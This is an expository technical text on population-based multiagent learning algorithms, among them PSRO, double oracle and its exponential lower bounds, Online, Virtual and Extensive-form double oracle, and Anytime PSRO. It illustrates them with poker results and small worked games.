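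Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On small4 the loss was 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. The team also tested the highest-level policy alone. Its loss was larger than the mixture's on the two smaller maps (14.7% instead of 5.5% on small2), and the team takes this as evidence that players need the meta-strategy during play as well as in training. But on small4 the single policy did better than the mixture, with a loss of 11.8%. The more consistent finding is that training against a mixture helps, whether or not the player uses one afterwards.

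Joint-policy correlation shows how well agents from separate training runs play together, which exploitability does not measure. Suppose two drivers who learn together settle on the left side of the road, and two others settle on the right. Each pair is in equilibrium, with zero exploitability, but a driver from one pair will crash into a driver from the other. Researchers who study coordination between strangers have since adopted the same kind of table under the name cross-play. For instance, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a test that pairs up the results of 320 training runs and sorts them into groups that play well together.

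### Choosing a solver for Leduc poker

Leduc poker has six cards: a jack, a queen and a king in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and gets a private card. The players bet, a shared card is revealed, and they bet again. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two raises per round. The two-player game has 936 information states, according to *α-Rank* (2019), few enough for a computer to find exact best responses and measure the true distance from equilibrium.

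Lanctot and colleagues made learning harder by offering all three betting actions at every turn, even when some were illegal. Choosing an illegal action incurred a penalty of 14, more than anyone can lose in a hand, and the program made a random legal move instead. The penalty makes this version general-sum. To measure exploitability, they removed the illegal actions from the finished policies and used the ordinary rules.

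DCH was run with three solvers: regret matching, the rule that CFR uses to choose actions; Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm; and projected replicator dynamics, which was new. In the two-player game, projected replicator dynamics gave the lowest exploitability, followed by regret matching. A regression over all the runs estimated that exploitability, summed over players, was about 0.40 lower with projected replicator dynamics than with Exp3, and about 0.34 lower with regret matching. With three players, both were about 0.95 lower than Exp3. The highest floor tested, γ = 0.4, worked best for reducing exploitability. For beating fixed opponents, a floor of 0.1 was better, and the choice of solver made little difference.

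Projected replicator dynamics was not clearly the best solver in later comparisons. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) compared it with the uniform mixture and α-Rank, which ranks combinations of policies by how long an evolutionary process would spend at each. In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank converged fastest and the uniform mixture came second, though projected replicator dynamics eventually reached a similar level. Replicator dynamics can also be chaotic even in tiny games, which makes it hard to know when to stop the simulation. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* repeated the two-player comparison and found similar curves, though they did not match the published ones exactly for every solver.

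Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, automated the design of solvers. Their system, AlphaEvolve, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the solver's code and keeps the versions that leave the lowest exploitability on four small games, including two-player Leduc. To keep noise out of the comparison, they used exact best responses instead of reinforcement learning.

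The search could produce one solver for training and another for the final mixture. This separation is useful because a probability floor gives new policies varied opponents during training, but also makes the finished player sometimes use its weakest early policies. The resulting solver was competitive with the best human designs across 18 games, but some of its parts mainly suited the four games used in training. When Li and colleagues removed those parts, the solver did better on unfamiliar games.

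### Leduc poker against neural fictitious self-play

The main competing method in the 2017 experiments was neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016). Fictitious play needs the average of all past best responses, which NFSP approximates without storing them. Each player has two neural networks. The first learns a best response by reinforcement learning from recent games. The second learns to imitate the first, using saved examples of the first network's actions in each situation. Because these examples are drawn evenly from all of training, the second network approximates this average.

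In the Leduc experiments, a player used the best-response network in about 10% of games and the average network in the rest. A player that always used the average network would produce no new best-response behaviour to imitate. Even sampling of past examples is also essential, since learning diverged when Heinrich and Silver kept only the most recent ones. The full method reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, measured as the average payoff of the best responses.

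Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO and DCH initially improved faster than NFSP, possibly because their mix of opponents was better than a uniform average. Their progress then levelled off, and NFSP reached lower exploitability in the two-player game. DCH was affected most, which they tentatively attribute to its out-of-date copies.

PSRO and DCH did score better against three fixed opponents: a random player, the average strategy from 500 iterations of CFR, and a predictable version of that strategy that always takes its most probable action. The random and predictable players have weaknesses to exploit, but the CFR strategy has very few in the two-player game. Its exploitability, summed over both players, is 0.064, so even a perfect opponent who took each seat half the time could win only 0.032 chips per hand. A better score against it may therefore only reflect a smaller loss.

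Lanctot and colleagues attribute these scores to PSRO training each policy to exploit other policies, some of them weak. The networks also have a memory, so they may recognise an opponent's habits during a hand and adjust. NFSP aims for a safe average instead. The team suggests that PSRO and DCH may be trading some precision for this adaptability.

The researchers attribute NFSP's lower final exploitability to where each method randomises. A PSRO player draws one policy before the hand and follows it to the end. To calculate this player's exploitability, they converted the mixture into a single policy that gives action probabilities at each information state. Each original policy's weight at a state depends on how likely the player is to draw it and how likely its own actions are to lead there. Suppose a player draws policy A or B with equal probability, and A always makes the bets that lead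 to a certain state while B makes them a quarter of the time. Then A determines 80% of the player's behaviour in that state and B 20%.

The meta-strategy mixes whole policies, so it cannot change their proportions in one situation without changing them everywhere else. Good poker requires a different balance of bluffing and folding in each situation, but a mixture of a few dozen policies has only a few dozen weights to adjust. NFSP's average network can learn separate probabilities for each situation, including those late in a hand. Extensive-form double oracle, a later variant of PSRO, can also vary its probabilities by situation because it mixes inside the game tree.

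## A number-picking game on which double oracle takes exponentially long

Double oracle must stop at an equilibrium in a finite game because there are only finitely many policies to add, but in the worst case it adds nearly all of them. Zhang and Sandholm constructed compact games in which this happens even though the equilibrium uses only one policy per player. Later algorithms have running-time bounds, but these depend on how many policies the algorithm has to find.

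### Climbing one number at a time

In the bigger-number game from *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, two players each pick a number at the same time. The player with the larger number wins 1 point from the other, or 2 points if the numbers differ by exactly one. Equal numbers score 0. With the numbers 0 to 7, the only equilibrium is for both players to pick 7, which never loses. If both start with 0, double oracle runs as follows.

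| Round | Each player's population | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response in the full game | Summed exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, earning 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2, earning 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 | 3, earning 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 to 3 | 3 | 4, earning 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 4 | 5, earning 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 to 5 | 5 | 6, earning 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 7, earning 2 | 4 |
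| 8 | 0 to 7 | 7 | Nothing earns more than 0 | 0 |

Against 0, the number 1 earns 2 points, while every larger number earns only 1. Once both players have 0 and 1, they play only 1 because it beats 0. The best response is then 2, and the pattern continues up to 7. Summed exploitability stays at 4, the highest value possible in this game, until the last round, so stopping the algorithm in round 7 would give a policy as exploitable as the initial one.

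Each restricted game in this run has only one equilibrium, and each equilibrium has only one best response, so a different rule for breaking ties would change nothing. Random starting numbers help only a little. The best response to any mixture of numbers up to M is at most M + 1, so the largest number in the populations rises by at most one per round. The larger of two random starting numbers is on average about two thirds of the way up the range, so about a third of the range still remains.

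In this game, double oracle would finish in fewer rounds if the oracles returned a certain number that is not a best response. If both players' oracles returned 7 in round 1, earning 1 point instead of 2, the algorithm would stop in round 2.

### A billion policies from thirty bits

Eight rounds are manageable, but the same game can have far more numbers and still have a short description. Each player writes a number in binary, one bit at a time from the left, without seeing the other's bits. With b bits, each player has 2ᵇ numbers to choose from.

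To score the game, a program does not have to remember the numbers. It only has to track the difference d between what the two players have written so far. Each new pair of bits changes the difference to

2d + (player 1's bit − player 2's bit)

Once d is 2 or more, it stays at 2 or more, so player 1 will win with a number that is larger by more than one. The same holds for player 2 if d is −2 or less. The program therefore only has to distinguish five cases: −2 or less, −1, 0, 1, and 2 or more. For example, if player 1 writes 100 (four) and player 2 writes 011 (three), the difference is 1 after every bit, and player 1 wins 2 points. If player 1's last bit had been 1, the difference would have ended at 2, and player 1 would have won 1 point.

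The game has at most five states after each bit, so its size grows only in proportion to b. A 30-bit game has about 150 states but gives each player 1,073,741,824 policies. The equilibrium policy is to write 1 every time, but double oracle starting from 0 would add every policy, which would take 34 years at one round per second.

The number of rounds is exponential in the size of this compact description but not in the size of the game tree, which is itself exponentially large because it has a separate branch for every sequence of bits. Poker researchers usually measure a game by the size of its tree, so the result does not show that double oracle is exponentially slow by their measure.

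### What each lower bound assumes

Zhang and Sandholm prove five lower bounds, all of order 2ᵇ rounds. The bounds differ in the type of game and in how unfavorable the algorithm's choices must be. In the table, "worst case" means the choice that makes the algorithm run longest. The last column shows the largest error tolerance at which the algorithm still takes exponentially long.

| Game | Type | Policies per player in the smallest equilibrium | Starting policies | Ties | Error |
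|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the string | Zero-sum, visible state | Order 2ᵇ | Any | Any rule | Exponentially small |
| Bigger number | Zero-sum, hidden state | 1 | Random | None arise | Constant |
| Bigger number without the bonus | Zero-sum, visible state | 1 | Random | Worst-case best responses | Constant |
| Incrementing game | General-sum tree, hidden state | 1 | Worst case | Worst-case equilibria | Order 1/b |
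| Matching pennies with easy side games | Zero-sum tree, visible state | 2 | Worst case | Worst case for both | Order 1/b |

In the string game, one player writes b bits and the other wins by guessing all of them. The writer has to mix over every string, so finding an exact equilibrium takes exponentially long. Finding an approximate one need not, because once both players have the same t strings, mixing them equally comes within about 1/t of equilibrium. The other four games are worse for double oracle because they have tiny equilibria, yet the algorithm still cannot get close to one quickly.

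Without the bonus for winning by exactly one, the first pair of differing bits decides the bigger-number game. Play can stop there, so neither player has to act without knowing the state. But every larger number is then an equally good response to 0, so the algorithm is slow only if the oracle always picks the smallest best response.

The two tree games depend most on worst-case choices. In the last one, chance selects one of b small games, and one player keeps adding policies that do not improve their payoff. Zhang and Sandholm note that this proof fails if the algorithm is changed to add a response only when it gains at least some fixed amount. The other four results still hold with this change. They leave open whether double oracle can be exponentially slow on a tree without worst-case choices, and whether a small change to the algorithm would guarantee polynomial time on zero-sum trees.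 Algorithms that build the restricted game inside the tree, such as Periodic Double Oracle (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023, *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games*), already have polynomial guarantees.

None of these results describes a typical game. Zhang and Sandholm write that, in practice, tens or hundreds of iterations are enough for strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. The robot's path-planning game, for example, took between 14 and 47 rounds. The bigger-number game is slow because its payoffs reward the smallest possible improvement over the opponent. In a game without this feature, the oracle may take larger steps.

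### Other algorithms face a similar limit

No algorithm using the same oracles can avoid this problem on every game. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, studied zero-sum games with N policies per player, assuming that looking up a payoff or finding a best response takes one unit of time. They proved that any algorithm needs time of order √N on some of these games, up to logarithmic factors, even to approximate the value of the game, and they gave an algorithm that achieves this. Without best-response oracles the time is of order N, so the oracles provide a quadratic speed-up but not an exponential one.

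For N = 2³⁰, √N is 32,768, which is far smaller than a billion but still doubles with every two extra bits. The bound applies to algorithms that get information about the game only from the oracles, so it does not rule out faster methods that use a game's particular structure. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove a related worst case for every meta-strategy solver that uses only the restricted game's payoffs.

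### Regret and multiplicative weights

One way to get a bound is to keep both players' regret small over repeated play, as CFR does. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single policy. In a zero-sum game, the summed exploitability of the players' average strategies is at most the sum of their average regrets.

Multiplicative weights is a standard method for keeping regret small. The player gives every policy a weight and plays each with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the weight of policy s changes by the rule

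w(s) ← w(s) × exp(η × what s would have earned)

where the learning rate η controls the size of the change. Suppose rock, paper and scissors all have weight 1, η is ln 2 and the opponent plays rock. The weights become 1, 2 and ½, so the player next chooses paper with probability 4/7.

If payoffs range from 0 to 1 and there are n policies, average regret after T rounds is at most √(ln n / 2T). This bound grows slowly with n. After 10,000 rounds, it is 0.019 for a thousand policies and 0.032 for a billion. But the player has to store and update a weight for every policy, which is impossible when there are too many to list.

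### Online Double Oracle

Online Double Oracle avoids this by keeping weights only for the policies found so far. Dinh, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Online Double Oracle*, have each player repeat these steps:

1. Play the mixture given by the current weights, then update the weights.
2. Find the best response in the full game to the opponent's average play since the last addition to the player's own population.
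3. If the response is new, add it to the population and reset all the weights to be equal.

Plain double oracle solves the restricted game before calling the oracle, whereas this method may call it after a single update. It also does not need the opponent's cooperation. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, an equilibrium player earns nothing on average, while a player with small regret shifts towards paper.

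If the final populations have k₁ and k₂ policies, the summed exploitability of the average strategies after T rounds is at most

√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T)

or order √(k ln k / T), where k is the larger population. The factor k comes from the resets. Each addition starts a new learning problem with its own regret, and a run that ends with k policies has gone through k of them. With 100 policies per player and payoffs from 0 to 1, the bound guarantees a summed exploitability of 0.1 after about 92,000 rounds. That many oracle calls is feasible when a shortest-path search supplies the response, but not when each one requires a reinforcement learning run.

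The size of the full game does not appear in the formula, but it can still determine k. Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that k may equal the total number of policies and that nobody has proved a useful upper limit on it. They expect k to depend on the number of policies the equilibrium uses. In their experiments on random payoff tables, k levelled off as they added more policies to the game while keeping the number used by the equilibrium fixed.

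They also checked 15 payoff tables based on well-known games and found that the equilibria used few of the policies. The equilibrium for Connect Four used 23 of 1,470, the one for Go on a 3 × 3 board used 13 of 1,933, and none used more than 27. These tables contain only a sample of the possible policies, since even tic-tac-toe has far more than the 880 listed for it.

A small equilibrium does not guarantee that Online Double Oracle finishes quickly. The equilibrium of the bigger-number game uses one policy, but the algorithm would still have to work up from 0 one number at a time, because no best response exceeds the opponent's largest number by more than one. In that game k equals the number of policies in the full game, so the bound does not help.

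### Giving newcomers a history

Resetting the weights discards everything the player has learned about the older policies. *Virtual Double Oracle*, by Wang and colleagues, instead gives each new policy the weight it would now have if it had been in the population from the start.

This takes much less work than replaying the past. A policy's total payoff over τ rounds equals τ times its payoff against the opponent's average strategy over those rounds. One evaluation against that average therefore gives the policy's whole history, and its weight is

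w(s) = exp(η × τ × payoff of s against the opponent's average)

Suppose two existing policies have weights 2 and 1, and a new policy's history gives it a weight of 3. The probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, so the first policy remains twice as likely as the second. Online Double Oracle would give each of the three policies a probability of 1/3.

The player could not use the newcomer in earlier rounds, so the regret bound includes an insertion cost for each addition. The cost is the logarithm of the total weight after the addition divided by the total before it. Here that is ln(6/3) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If C₁ and C₂ are the players' total insertion costs, each starting from one policy, then the summed exploitability within the final populations is at most

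(C₁ + C₂) / (ηT) + η

when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If both totals are at most ck for some constant c, setting η = √(2ck/T) gives a bound of 2√(2ck/T), which is of order √(k/T).

Online Double Oracle incurs a term of ln j each time it restarts with j policies, and these terms sum to about 364 by the time it has 100 policies. If each new policy took half of the play, the terms for Virtual Double Oracle would sum to 99 × ln 2, or about 69. The difference grows slowly, because removing ln k from the bound lowers it by a factor of only √ln k, which is 2.1 for 100 policies and 2.6 for 1,000.

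The bound of order √(k/T) requires total insertion costs to grow at most in proportion to k. This holds if no new policy receives more than some fixed share of play, such as 90%, but the algorithm doesn't enforce such a limit. The insertion cost is ln 100, or about 4.6, for a new policy that receives 99% of play, and can be far higher for one that receives nearly all of it. Wang and colleagues measured the highest ratio of total insertion cost to population size in six settings, over runs of up to 65,536 rounds. It was 0.71 in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, and 1.03 in Leduc poker. On random payoff tables it rose from 2.77 with 25 policies per player to 3.96 with 250. These values support the condition at the sizes tested, but the increase on random tables leaves some doubt about much larger games.

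The bound also covers only deviations to policies that the players have already found. In the bigger-number game, players who know only 0 to 3 and both play 3 have no regret within their populations, but each could gain 2 points by playing 4. Exploitability in the full game also includes the gains available from undiscovered policies, which the theorem does not bound.

### Tests of Virtual Double Oracle

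A long history can also concentrate the weights too heavily on one policy. Their exponents grow with the number of rounds, so after a long run almost all of the probability may go to the policy that did best against the opponent's average past play. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a discounted version that divides the exponent by a constant β when a new policy is added. With β = 1 this is Virtual Double Oracle, and as β grows the weights approach the equal weights of Online Double Oracle.

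The table compares the methods on six games after 200 best-response checks per player. It gives half the summed exploitability, with payoffs scaled so that the largest is 1. The first three columns are for average play during learning, and the last is for the restricted game's equilibrium in plain double oracle. Goofspiel is a bidding game with cards, and in Colonel Blotto players divide 10 coins among three fields.

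| Game | Online Double Oracle | Virtual Double Oracle | Discounted, best β | Plain double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.00186 | 0.00182 | 0.00120 | About 0 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0142 | 0.00969 | 0.00991 | 0.00481 |
| Leduc with eight cards | 0.0139 | 0.00780 | 0.00822 | 0.00504 |
| Goofspiel, four cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.0120 |
| Liar's dice, five-sided | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 |
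| Colonel Blotto | 0.0260 | 0.0915 | 0.00861 | About 0 |

Virtual Double Oracle improved on Online Double Oracle in five games, by about a third in Leduc poker, but did much worse in Blotto. The discounted version beat Online Double Oracle in all six games. However, Wang and colleagues chose β for each game after seeing the results, and the best value ranged from 2 to 50, so a user who had to choose β in advance might get worse results.

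Plain double oracle had the lowest exploitability in every game. It solved each restricted game exactly, which is easy at this size. The online methods are designed for cases where exact solutions are impractical, and these experiments do not show how much they would help there.

A full history also lost its advantage in several games when the oracle was unreliable. To imitate a badly trained response, Wang and colleagues replaced the oracle's action with a random one at 10% of information states. In Leduc poker, Virtual Double Oracle then scored 0.0307 and Online Double Oracle 0.0218. Strong discounting, with β = 50, lowered the score to 0.0166. Wang and colleagues suggest that the full history gives too much weight to early, noisy responses. If so, PSRO with reinforcement learning would also need a strong discount.

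### When a small game is enough

All of these methods work well if a large game contains a small one that the algorithm can find and need not leave. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) gives a condition that guarantees this. A player's N policies include a small, unknown set R of r policies, each of which earns more than any policy outside R, whatever the opponent does. The paper's example is a debate between AI systems in which the policies are possible texts and only a tiny fraction are grammatical and relevant.

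In their definition, a policy in R always earns at least 1, and a policy outside R earns at most some ρ below 1. The best response to any mixture is therefore in R. A double oracle player who starts inside R can add at most r − 1 policies, however large N is.

Buzaglo and colleagues use this property to control swap regret, a stricter measure than ordinary regret. Swap regret is how much a player could have gained by replacing each policy with another wherever they used it, such as playing paper every time they had played rock. If all players have low swap regret, their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the players' choices may depend on one another. This holds in general-sum games too. The algorithm's total swap regret after T rounds is of order √(T r³ ln r), which does not depend on N. If there is no hidden set, the algorithm still keeps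 ordinary regret to order √(T ln N).

To make each round's running time independent of N as well, the algorithm needs a stronger oracle than double oracle does. This oracle finds the best response after adding a random bonus to each policy's payoff, which avoids the limit that Hazan and Koren proved for ordinary oracles. The paper is theoretical and leaves tests with language models to future work.

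The condition is much stronger than double oracle needs. In the earlier game with rock, paper, scissors and 97 spare strategies, double oracle found the equilibrium with three policies, even though the game does not meet the condition. Against paper, rock loses 1 while a spare strategy loses only 0.5, so rock, paper and scissors do not always do better than the spare strategies. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the condition may be too restrictive outside settings like debate, and suggest letting the set of good policies depend on what the opponent does.

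The bigger-number game fails the condition for a similar reason. Although 7 is the equilibrium, 6 earns more than 7 against 5, and no set smaller than the whole game meets the condition. Requiring a small equilibrium would not be enough either, because according to *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022), the √N limit on algorithms with best-response oracles holds even for games with an equilibrium of one policy per player.

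Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, give a condition that covers the game with 97 spare strategies. It uses the game's threshold dimension, which is the length of the longest staircase in the payoffs. A staircase is a sequence of policies for each player in which one player does well when their policy is at least as far along as the opponent's, and clearly worse otherwise. If the threshold dimension is finite for a given payoff gap, a version of double oracle in which the players take turns adding policies finds an approximate equilibrium in finitely many rounds, even if the game has infinitely many policies.

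The 97 spare strategies are identical, so they can supply only one step, and no staircase in that game has more than four steps. In the bigger-number game, all the numbers form one staircase, because a number earns at least 0 against itself or any smaller number and loses at least 1 to any larger one. This explains why the two games behave so differently. But the bound on the number of rounds is exponential in the threshold dimension and grows very quickly as the permitted error shrinks, so it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how long a run will take.

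## Extensive-form double oracle and exploitability that rises during training

PSRO has two weaknesses that can appear long before a run nears its worst case. A player draws one policy before play and keeps it to the end, so PSRO cannot combine the good parts of two policies without training a third. Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next, so a run that stops early may return a player that is easier to beat than the initial one.

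### Rock-paper-scissors at two tables

*XDO* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the drawback of committing to one policy with a game in which player 1 chooses one of two tables and both players then play rock-paper-scissors there. Player 1 has six policies, one for each move at each table. Player 2 has 3 × 3 = 9, because each policy must specify a move for both tables. With ten tables, player 1 would have 30 policies and player 2 would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

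Player 2 could reach equilibrium with three policies by playing "rock at both tables", "paper at both" and "scissors at both" with probability one third each. But PSRO adds whatever policies the oracle returns, and these rarely form such a small set. McAleer and colleagues ran PSRO 150 times with exact best responses and random starting populations, and in 122 runs it added all nine of player 2's policies.

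Suppose player 2 has found "rock at both" and "paper at both". PSRO has to add another policy before player 2 can play rock at the first table and paper at the second. In a large game that means another training run, even though the existing policies already include both moves. With ten tables, choosing rock or paper at each gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, but PSRO can use only the two it has found.

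### Switching policies inside the tree

Extensive-form double oracle (XDO) lets a player switch between policies at every information state. "Extensive form" is the game theorist's term for a game written as a tree. Each round has four steps:

1. At each information state, allow only the actions that at least one policy in the player's population would choose there.
2. Find an approximate equilibrium of this smaller tree with a method such as CFR. At information states outside the smaller tree, choose any action.
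3. Find each player's best response in the full game.
4. If neither player gains more than a set tolerance, stop. Otherwise add the responses and return to step 1.

In the two-table example, player 2 may now play rock or paper at each table, so the restricted game contains all four combinations. The player can also use different probabilities at each table. PSRO did not allow this in Leduc poker.

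XDO also has a much better limit on the number of rounds than PSRO. A best response that used only allowed actions could not beat the restricted equilibrium, so every round except the last must add a new action. That action leads to at least one information state that the restricted game did not include. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the total number of information states for both players, including those at the end of the game. For PSRO, the limit is the number of deterministic policies, which is exponential in the number of information states.

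XDO can finish in far fewer rounds than its limit because one best response can add actions in many places at once. Suppose chance picks one of k identical matching games, both players see which one, and each then chooses one of n actions. XDO needs at most 2n rounds, however large k is. With ten games of three actions each, XDO needs at most 6 rounds, while the best known limit for PSRO is 2 × 3¹⁰ = 118,098.

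PSRO may finish long before that limit. McAleer and colleagues prove only that it sometimes needs at least k(n − 1) + 1 rounds, or 21 in this example, when the payoffs differ slightly from game to game. The equilibrium then has n − 1 independent probabilities in each of k games, while a mixture of K policies has only K − 1 adjustable weights. Zhang and Sandholm later proved exponential lower bounds for game trees.

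### Results in poker and betting games

In Leduc poker with exact best responses, XDO had lower exploitability after 7 rounds than PSRO had after 150. It reached a summed exploitability of 0.1 in less than a twentieth of the rounds PSRO needed. When each best response requires a long training run, this difference could determine whether the method is usable.

A round of XDO involves more work than a round of PSRO, so McAleer and colleagues also measured exploitability against the number of game states visited, comparing XDO with CFR+, a faster variant of CFR. They used a version of Leduc in which every action has an identical copy. CFR+ updates all the copies, while XDO mostly leaves them out, and XDO reached lower exploitability for the same number of states. Its advantage shrank when the oracle chose at random among equally good responses, since it then added more of the copies. XDO also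 did somewhat better than CFR+ in a small version of Oshi-Zumo, a game where players bet coins to push a token towards the opponent's side.

For larger games, the paper introduces Neural XDO. At each decision, the player picks a policy from the population instead of an action from a list, and that policy makes the move. Neural XDO solves this restricted game with NFSP, the neural version of fictitious play, and trains new best responses by reinforcement learning. In Leduc with 20 copies of each action, it had lower exploitability than PSRO or NFSP alone for the same number of training games. It also beat PSRO in a continuous-action game in which two players adjust a set of numbers, one to raise a function's value and the other to lower it.

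### The price of a larger restricted game

With five policies per player, PSRO solves a table of 25 cells, while XDO solves a tree that may already be close to the size of the full game. XDO saves work only if an equilibrium needs few of the available actions at most information states, as in the games with copied actions. If most actions matter, solving the full game from the beginning would be faster.

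XDO's game tree cannot become larger than the full game's. Neural XDO has no such limit, because each round adds another policy to choose from at every decision. Its solver also needs more training as the population grows. In the continuous game, McAleer and colleagues skipped the solver for the first five rounds, then trained it for a million steps and increased the number of steps by 50% each round. Ten rounds later, that schedule requires about 58 million steps per round. In ordinary Kuhn and Leduc poker, where the full game is small, Neural XDO was less competitive because it spent so much time on the restricted game.

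Tree-exploiting PSRO limits this growth. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) keep a simplified tree in which each branch stands for a whole learned policy. A player follows the chosen policy until the next decision point in the simplified tree. The program adds each new policy at only M information states per player. Adding it at every information state would have given the tree 3,000 to 4,000 information states after five rounds. The program chooses the M states at random, favoring those where the new policy would help most. Each state's score is the probability of reaching it multiplied by the gain from using the new policy there. For example, a gain of 3 at a state reached 20% of the time scores 0.6, while a gain of 10 at a state reached 1% of the time scores 0.1.

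### Bargaining without empty threats

A restricted game in tree form also allows training targets that a payoff table does not, such as subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose a seller threatens to reject anything below 9, although walking away would leave them with only 2. If the buyer believes the threat and offers 9, the seller never has to carry it out, so these strategies can form a Nash equilibrium. Subgame perfect equilibrium requires equilibrium play in every subgame, including those the players never reach. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts where the player to move knows exactly what has happened, and that contains either all or none of the points a player cannot tell apart. The seller's threat violates this requirement because, after an offer of 5, the seller would do better to accept.

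Konicki and colleagues find such equilibria by solving the smallest subgames first, then holding those solutions fixed while solving the larger ones. They tested these equilibria as targets in a bargaining game, where two players divide five to seven items of three types. Each player has private values for the items and a private outside offer to fall back on. The players take turns for at most five rounds, and each turn they can propose a split, accept the other's proposal or walk out. They can also reveal whether their outside offer is worth more than 5, half of the items' total value of 10.

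Tree-exploiting PSRO got closer to equilibrium than ordinary PSRO did, even with M = 1, and worked best with M = 4 or 8. A larger M covers more of the game early in training, but it spreads a fixed number of simulations over more paths, which makes each payoff estimate less accurate.

With M = 4 or 8, exploitability also fell faster when new policies trained against a subgame perfect equilibrium than when they trained against an ordinary Nash equilibrium. When Konicki and colleagues judged both versions by an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the tree, randomly relabelling the runs produced an equally large difference 0.7% of the time for M = 4 and 0.6% for M = 8. Results for other values of M were less consistent. Konicki and colleagues suggest that an equilibrium that depends on empty threats may be especially easy to exploit in the full game, but say this needs further work.

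### When a new policy makes the player worse

In a game with only one move, XDO is the same as double oracle, so it does not prevent exploitability from rising during training. This can happen with only three policies, for example when B beats A by 1, C beats B by 5 and A beats C by 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| **C** | −1 | 5 | 0 |

If both players start with A, each could gain 1 by switching to B, so summed exploitability is 2. Double oracle adds B, which beats A, so both players now play only B in the restricted game. But each could then gain 5 by switching to C, so summed exploitability rises to 10.

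The same two policies allow a much safer choice. If a player uses A with probability p and B otherwise, an opponent wins p on average by playing B and 5(1 − p) − p = 5 − 6p by playing C. The two are equal at p = 5/7, where the opponent wins 5/7 either way. This is the least-exploitable mixture of A and B, meaning the one that loses least to best responses from the full game. If both players use it, the sum is 10/7, or about 1.43.

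| Population | Double oracle's mixture | Summed exploitability | Least-exploitable mixture | Summed exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 2 | A | 2 |
| A, B | B | 10 | A 5/7, B 2/7 | 10/7 |
| A, B, C | A 5/7, B 1/7, C 1/7 | 0 | The same | 0 |

*Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extends a game of this kind to nine policies, and double oracle's exploitability rises in every round except the last. The paper proposes anytime double oracle, which solves a separate restricted game for each player. In that game, the player may use only the policies in their population, while the opponent may use any policy in the full game. The solution gives the player's least exploitable mixture, and the algorithm trains the opponent's next policy against it. Adding policies to the population keeps all the old mixtures available, so the player's best guaranteed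 payoff cannot fall and exploitability cannot rise. A user can therefore stop after any round without getting a worse answer than an earlier round gave.

The algorithm needs an oracle that returns new policies. Against the mixture of 5/7 and 2/7, B and C are equally good responses. If the oracle returned B, which is already in the population, the algorithm could stay at 10/7 forever. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that finding new responses could be difficult with reinforcement learning.

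### Regret minimization against a best response

A large game has too many opponent policies to list, so solving these one-sided games directly is impossible. McAleer and colleagues use a method from 2012, regret minimization against a best response, that needs only an oracle:

1. Give every policy in the player's population the same weight.
2. Find the opponent's best response to the current mixture in the full game.
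3. Shift weight towards the policies that do well against that response, using a rule with low regret such as multiplicative weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then return the average mixture.

When A and B each have half the weight, the opponent's best response is C, which wins 2 on average. Against C, A earns 1 and B loses 5, so weight moves to A. Once A has more than 5/7 of the weight, the opponent's best response becomes B. Against B, A loses 1 and B ties, so weight moves back to B. The average weights settle near 5/7 on A and 2/7 on B.

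The opponent has no regret, because each response is the best one against the mixture it faces, so the only error comes from the player adjusting the weights. If this player's total regret after n repetitions is R, the average mixture's guaranteed payoff is within R/n of the best possible for that population. If the error is at most ε for each player, summed exploitability can rise by at most 2ε from one round to the next.

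In a test on Leduc poker, this procedure computed 100 exact best responses per round, which would be far too many if each one took a full reinforcement learning run. Anytime PSRO therefore trains a single opponent policy, adjusts the mixture during that training, and adds the opponent policy to the population at the end of the round. This takes no more training games than PSRO and does not need a payoff table, but the guarantee no longer holds because the opponent's response is only approximate.

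Anytime PSRO did about as well as PSRO in Leduc poker with deep reinforcement learning, and its exploitability fell more smoothly. It did better than PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. In a game with continuous actions, PSRO took about five million training games to become less exploitable than its random starting policy, and Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than PSRO throughout. However, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2024) found in *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that Anytime PSRO's exploitability varied more than PSRO's in a tiny version of Battleship, perhaps because the rounds were too short for the weights to settle.

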